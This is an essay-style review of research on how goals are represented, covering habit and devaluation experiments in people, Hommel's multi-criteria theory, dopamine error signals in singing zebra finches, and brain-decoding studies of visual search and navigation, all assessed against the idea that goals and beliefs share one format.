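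In a version with loud noises instead of shocks, some of the 72 participants practised 96 times with each signal over two days. Again, participants mostly stopped responding to the harmless signal. There was weak evidence that training had an effect, but the group with the most practice was no less flexible than the group with the least. In a third experiment, 43 people earned coins by responding to symbols, and then a "stock market crash" made some of the coins worthless. They had seen some symbols 160 times and others 32 times, but the extra practice didn't make them less flexible.

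The other two attempts repeated Tricomi's experiment. In one, people trained for one day pressed about 2,105 times, and those trained for three days pressed about 11,407 times. Both groups reduced their pressing for the snack they had just eaten by a similar amount. In a faster test afterwards, with 27 chances to press for each snack, people pressed about 22 times for the one they still wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

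de Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people have no habits. Some participants did go on responding for things that had lost their value, and what the experimenters failed to do was increase this by training them for longer. A few days may be too little practice, since a diary study found that new habits took 66 days on average to form. People may also have habits that they can override when they are paying attention.

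Two other research groups tried to repeat Tricomi's finding and also found no effect of longer training. Most of their participants didn't adjust to the change in the snack's value, whether their training was short or long. Both groups suggested that the task might produce habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, thought that these participants might still want the snack. Someone who is full can collect sweets for later, or press because there is nothing else to do.

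They therefore replaced the snacks with money and made one of the two outcomes cost money instead of earning it. Among 107 students, the amount of training again made no difference, and most adjusted their behaviour. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the change. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the other two groups and found that apparent habits were also more common among people who still found the snack appealing. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three further experiments, in which pressing a key began to make a reward less likely instead of more likely. People with three days of training slowed down as much as those with less.

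So people's representations of outcomes seem to control what they do in these tasks, even after thousands of repetitions. The studies also show how hard it is to infer a goal from behaviour. A man who keeps pressing to get popcorn after eating a large bowl of it could be acting out of habit, or he could want more for later.

How people learned about the change is also relevant to the dispute about format. The rats had to be ill, and some had to taste the food again. The students only had to be told that a wire was disconnected, and this new belief stopped a practised foot movement almost at once. This supports the view that beliefs and goals are closely connected in people, though a good link between two formats would explain it as well as a single format would.

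### One end state or many criteria?

In Hommel's theory, GOALIATH, a goal is a set of criteria for selecting actions, and the criteria may be unrelated to each other. He thinks it is misleading to describe a person's goal as a single thing, and that this is probably true of goals in general. Devaluation experiments make such a description seem natural because they usually change one result at a time, so the rat's goal appears to be just the pellet.

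The theory starts from *event files*, which the brain forms by linking the motor pattern of a movement with codes for what the movement felt like and what it brought about. Someone who has often grasped cups has event files that join a hand movement to the codes "grasp" and "cup". Activating a code activates every file that contains it. Criteria come from hunger, the need for company, instructions and other sources, and they all activate files at the same time. The file that best matches the criteria controls the movement. For example, a woman who is hungry and wants to see her friends might invite them to dinner.

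Suppose the carpenter wants to drive the nail flush, quickly, and without waking a customer's baby in the next room. Her options might match these criteria as follows.

| Action | Flush nail | Quick | Quiet | Criteria matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer the nail | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Squeeze it in slowly with a clamp | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Leave it alone | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

The criteria for choosing an action vary in strength over time. If someone avoids using a hammer so as not to wake a baby, but the baby wakes up anyway, quiet matters less and the person picks up the hammer. Hommel expects people to be inconsistent because these criteria shift and nothing guarantees that they form a coherent plan.

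Hommel cites evidence that people represent the results of an action before they act. They start a movement faster if its expected effect is compatible with it. If a key press will make a picture of a face appear, brain areas that respond to faces become active before the press, and areas that respond to houses do so if the picture will show a house. He admits that this activity could be a by-product that doesn't help cause the movement.

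As evidence that several criteria work at once, Hommel cites experiments in which people can't keep to the task they were given. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, and they are slower if the word names a different colour. Hommel thinks curiosity may be supplying its own criterion, whereas psychologists usually call this a failure of control. He points out that irrelevant information has much less effect when people already know what it will be. Also, when people reach for a target, other possible targets continue to influence the hand long after it has started moving.

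The evidence that criteria can be separate from any particular task is weaker. People did an unrelated task faster after repeating rapid speech aloud or reading the names of fast animals, as if "fast" had become a criterion by itself. Hommel notes that researchers dispute whether some findings of this kind can be replicated.

This evidence makes it unlikely that people pursue one goal at a time and shut out everything else. But a goal could still be a representation of an end state, because someone could have several goals, each with its own end state, and choose an action that serves most of them. The table also suggests a problem with treating all criteria alike. Leaving the nail alone matches as many criteria as hammering it does, yet it would be odd to say that it serves the carpenter's purpose equally well. Hommel could give "flush" more weight, but then "flush" seems to be the carpenter's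 goal, and the other criteria seem to be limits on how she pursues it.

GOALIATH also does not easily explain goals that nobody has reached before, such as building the first aeroplane, because event files record effects that a person has experienced. Hommel can say that instructions create new links between codes, and inventors might instruct themselves. But they would still need a way to combine familiar codes into a representation of a flying machine, which is close to what Castelfranchi means by a goal.

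Although Hommel rejects single goals, his view of format resembles Castelfranchi's. He holds that the same representations, event files, serve both perception and action. The expected effect in a file helps to select the movement and is then compared with what happened. His claim is narrower than the shared-format thesis because it covers perceptions and planned movements, not every belief.

### A finch that hears itself go wrong

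Song is a better test than food of whether brains compare outcomes with a stored target, because a musical note is right or wrong only in relation to what the player wanted to play, while a pellet tastes good whatever the rat was trying to do. A young male zebra finch hears an adult sing, usually memorises the song by about 35 days of age, and then practises until about 90 days, listening to himself.

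In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues used a computer to play a 50-millisecond burst of sound over one chosen syllable of adult finches' songs, a little under half the times a bird sang it. To the bird, this should have sounded as if it had sung the syllable badly. The researchers recorded from 125 neurons in 26 birds, in a part of the midbrain that sends dopamine, a chemical involved in learning, to an area the birds need for learning songs.

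Seventeen of the neurons responded to the apparent mistakes. Their firing fell by 75 per cent on average, starting about 58 milliseconds after the burst. When the burst didn't come, the same neurons fired about 77 per cent faster than usual at the moment it would have come. Gadagkar and colleagues also played recordings of the song, with and without the distortion, to birds that weren't singing. The neurons responded no differently to the two versions, so they hadn't just been reacting to an unpleasant noise.

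The neurons' activity depended on how often a syllable had been distorted, as well as on whether it sounded right. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about half of the time and another about a fifth of the time. When the syllables were left undistorted, firing rose by 67 per cent for the often-distorted one and 22 per cent for the other. The birds seem to have adjusted how good they expected each syllable to be. An explanation therefore has to cover two comparisons, one between the song and a target and one between the song's quality and the expected quality.

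The burst in adult finches could reflect a comparison with a target or, as a supporter of active inference might say, only a violated prediction, since an adult has sung the same song thousands of times. Young birds help to separate these explanations because they don't yet sing the song they are learning. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) measured dopamine in six young males as they practised 25 syllables between 61 and 100 days of age. Dopamine rose after attempts that were closer to the adult version of the syllable than recent attempts had been, and fell after attempts that were further away. If dopamine registered only surprise, it should have responded in the same way to unusually good and unusually bad attempts.

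Suppose that dopamine tracks how an attempt at a song compares with recent attempts, and that one attempt is 10 units from the adult version. If the last 11 attempts were 12 units away on average, dopamine should rise. Two weeks later, when recent attempts average 8 units away, the same attempt should make dopamine fall. A comparator that registered only the distance to the target would output 10 both times. Kasdin and colleagues found that recent attempts did help to predict dopamine, as the example requires.

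The adult song is an imperfect stand-in for the target. Dopamine also predicted how a bird's song would change over the next few hundred attempts. If dopamine steers the song, attempts that raise dopamine will tend to resemble the adult version whether or not the bird has a target. However, when a young bird was adding a feature of its tutor's syllable to its own, attempts that included the feature came with more dopamine. This suggests that what the bird had heard from its tutor mattered, and not only how its own song was changing.

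The finch may be the best natural example of Castelfranchi's single picture with two uses. The bird first stores a record of what an adult sang, and then sings until its own song matches that record. The experiments support the claim that the bird compares its song with a target, but Kasdin and colleagues say that nobody knows how the brain stores the target or makes the comparison. The bird might use its memory of the adult's song directly, or it might make a separate copy in a code suited to singing.

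### Looking for a car in the street

Visual search is a more direct test of the shared format. Someone looking for her car in a busy street holds in mind roughly what it looks like, and this helps her notice it faster. Leonardo Chelazzi and colleagues studied how this works in monkeys in *A neural basis for visual search in inferior temporal cortex* (1993). They showed a monkey a picture, took it away, and then showed it again among others. The monkey had to look at the picture it had seen before.

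Neurons that responded strongly to the first picture stayed more active than usual while the screen was blank. When the choices appeared, neurons at first responded to all the pictures. About a tenth of a second before the monkey moved its eyes, the response to the wrong pictures faded and the response to the target became dominant. The same neurons that helped the monkey see a picture also seem to have helped it remember the picture as a target and select it.

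In people, researchers often look for such overlap with a *decoder*, a program that learns which patterns of brain activity go with which pictures. They train it on activity from people looking at pictures, then test it on activity from people only thinking of one. If it does better than chance, the two sets of patterns have something in common. In *Decoding reveals the contents of visual working memory in early visual areas* (2009), Stephenie Harrison and Frank Tong showed people two striped patterns and asked them to remember one. A decoder identified the pattern from activity in the visual cortex while they remembered it more than 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The activity also resembled the response to stripes that people saw but were ignoring.

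A search target is closer to a goal than a remembered pattern is. In *A neural basis for real-world visual search in human occipitotemporal cortex* (2011), Marius Peelen and Sabine Kastner had people prepare to look for either cars or people in photographs of scenes. Even when no photograph appeared, activity in the part of the visual cortex that responds to objects resembled the activity that seeing cars or people produces. The clearer this preparatory activity was, the better a person did at the search. In the earliest visual area, which registers fine detail, stronger preparatory activity went with worse performance. A detailed image of one particular car probably doesn't help much when the scene could contain any car.

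Peelen and Kastner's result is among the best current evidence for the shared-format thesis. The brain seems to use some of the same code for seeing a car and for looking for one. But the result also suggests that the most useful target isn't a copy of any perception, and other experiments show how much targets and perceptions can differ.

### From stripes to a line

In *Unveiling the abstract format of mnemonic representations* (2022), Yuna Kwak and Clayton Curtis asked people to remember the angle of a set of stripes or the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving. Although the two look very different, a decoder trained on brain activity from people remembering stripes could also predict the direction of the dots they were remembering, and vice versa. Kwak and Curtis then mapped the activity in the visual cortex onto the places in the visual field that it represents. In both cases,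 the map showed something like a single line at the remembered angle.

People had apparently discarded the stripes and dots and kept only the angle, which was all they needed to answer. So the brain doesn't always keep a perception's format when it stores information for later use. Anyone who thinks a goal is just a stored perception put to a new use has to allow for such changes in format.

Kwak and Curtis's finding doesn't refute the shared-format thesis, because the line isn't a format that only goals can have. It represented what the person had seen as well as guiding the answer. The format here seems to depend on the task, and a person who had to describe the dots to a friend might have stored them differently. The finding is more of a problem for people who expect a goal and a belief about the same thing to look alike in the brain. Two beliefs about the same dots could also look different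 if they were used for different tasks.

In *Vectorial representation of spatial goals in the hippocampus of bats* (2017), Ayelet Sarel and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, as bats flew towards a place to land. Some neurons were tuned to the direction of the goal from the bat, and others to its distance. Many still signalled the direction when a screen hid the goal, so the bats must have been relying on memory. Together, direction and distance would guide a bat to its goal, but a bat would also need them to believe that a landing place is ahead on the left. The neurons may have represented that belief rather than a goal.

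In *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals* (2021), Raunak Basu and colleagues reported activity that is harder to describe as a record. Neurons in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, indicated where the animal was going next, from before it set off until it arrived. If the rat was about to go to the wrong place, the activity indicated that place and not the location of the reward. When the researchers briefly disturbed the activity at the start of a journey, rats went to the wrong place more often. This is some of the best evidence that an internal state about a future place helps to steer an animal there. A sceptic could still call the activity a prediction of where the rat would end up, but unlike an ordinary forecast, it would help to bring about what it predicted.

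### What a shared code would leave open

Suppose that future experiments go as well as possible for Castelfranchi, and a decoder trained on people who believe that a nail is flush can always identify when someone else wants a nail to be flush. We would still need more evidence to conclude that the belief and the goal are one kind of representation and differ only in use.

A person who wants a flush nail also knows what flush nails look like. When she thinks about her goal, she may recall that knowledge, and the decoder may be detecting the knowledge instead of the goal. Similarly, the people preparing to look for cars knew what cars look like and expected that one might appear. To separate the goal from the expectation, an experimenter could ask people to look for a car when they expect to see a person, and vice versa. If the shared activity followed what they were looking for and not what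 they expected, it would be a better candidate for the goal itself.

The decoder could also miss part of the goal. If Carruthers is right that desires contain pleasure, a decoder trained on pictures could succeed by detecting only the picture and not the pleasure. The rats that had to taste the sugar again show that an animal can represent a result without its present value affecting every action that leads to it.

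A decoder can also be right 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, when the patterns overlap only slightly. And it can learn to distinguish two pictures using brain activity that plays no part in what the person sees or does. Disturbing the activity, as Basu and colleagues did, is a stronger test because it shows whether behaviour depends on that activity.

Even a complete overlap would explain little about how the shared pattern is used, because something outside it would still have to make it work as a target in one case and as a record in the other. Psychologists know a fair amount about what a target does, such as speeding up the search for a parked car and ending it when the car comes into view. They know much less about what makes the brain treat an image of the car as something to look for rather than as a memory of where it was parked yesterday.
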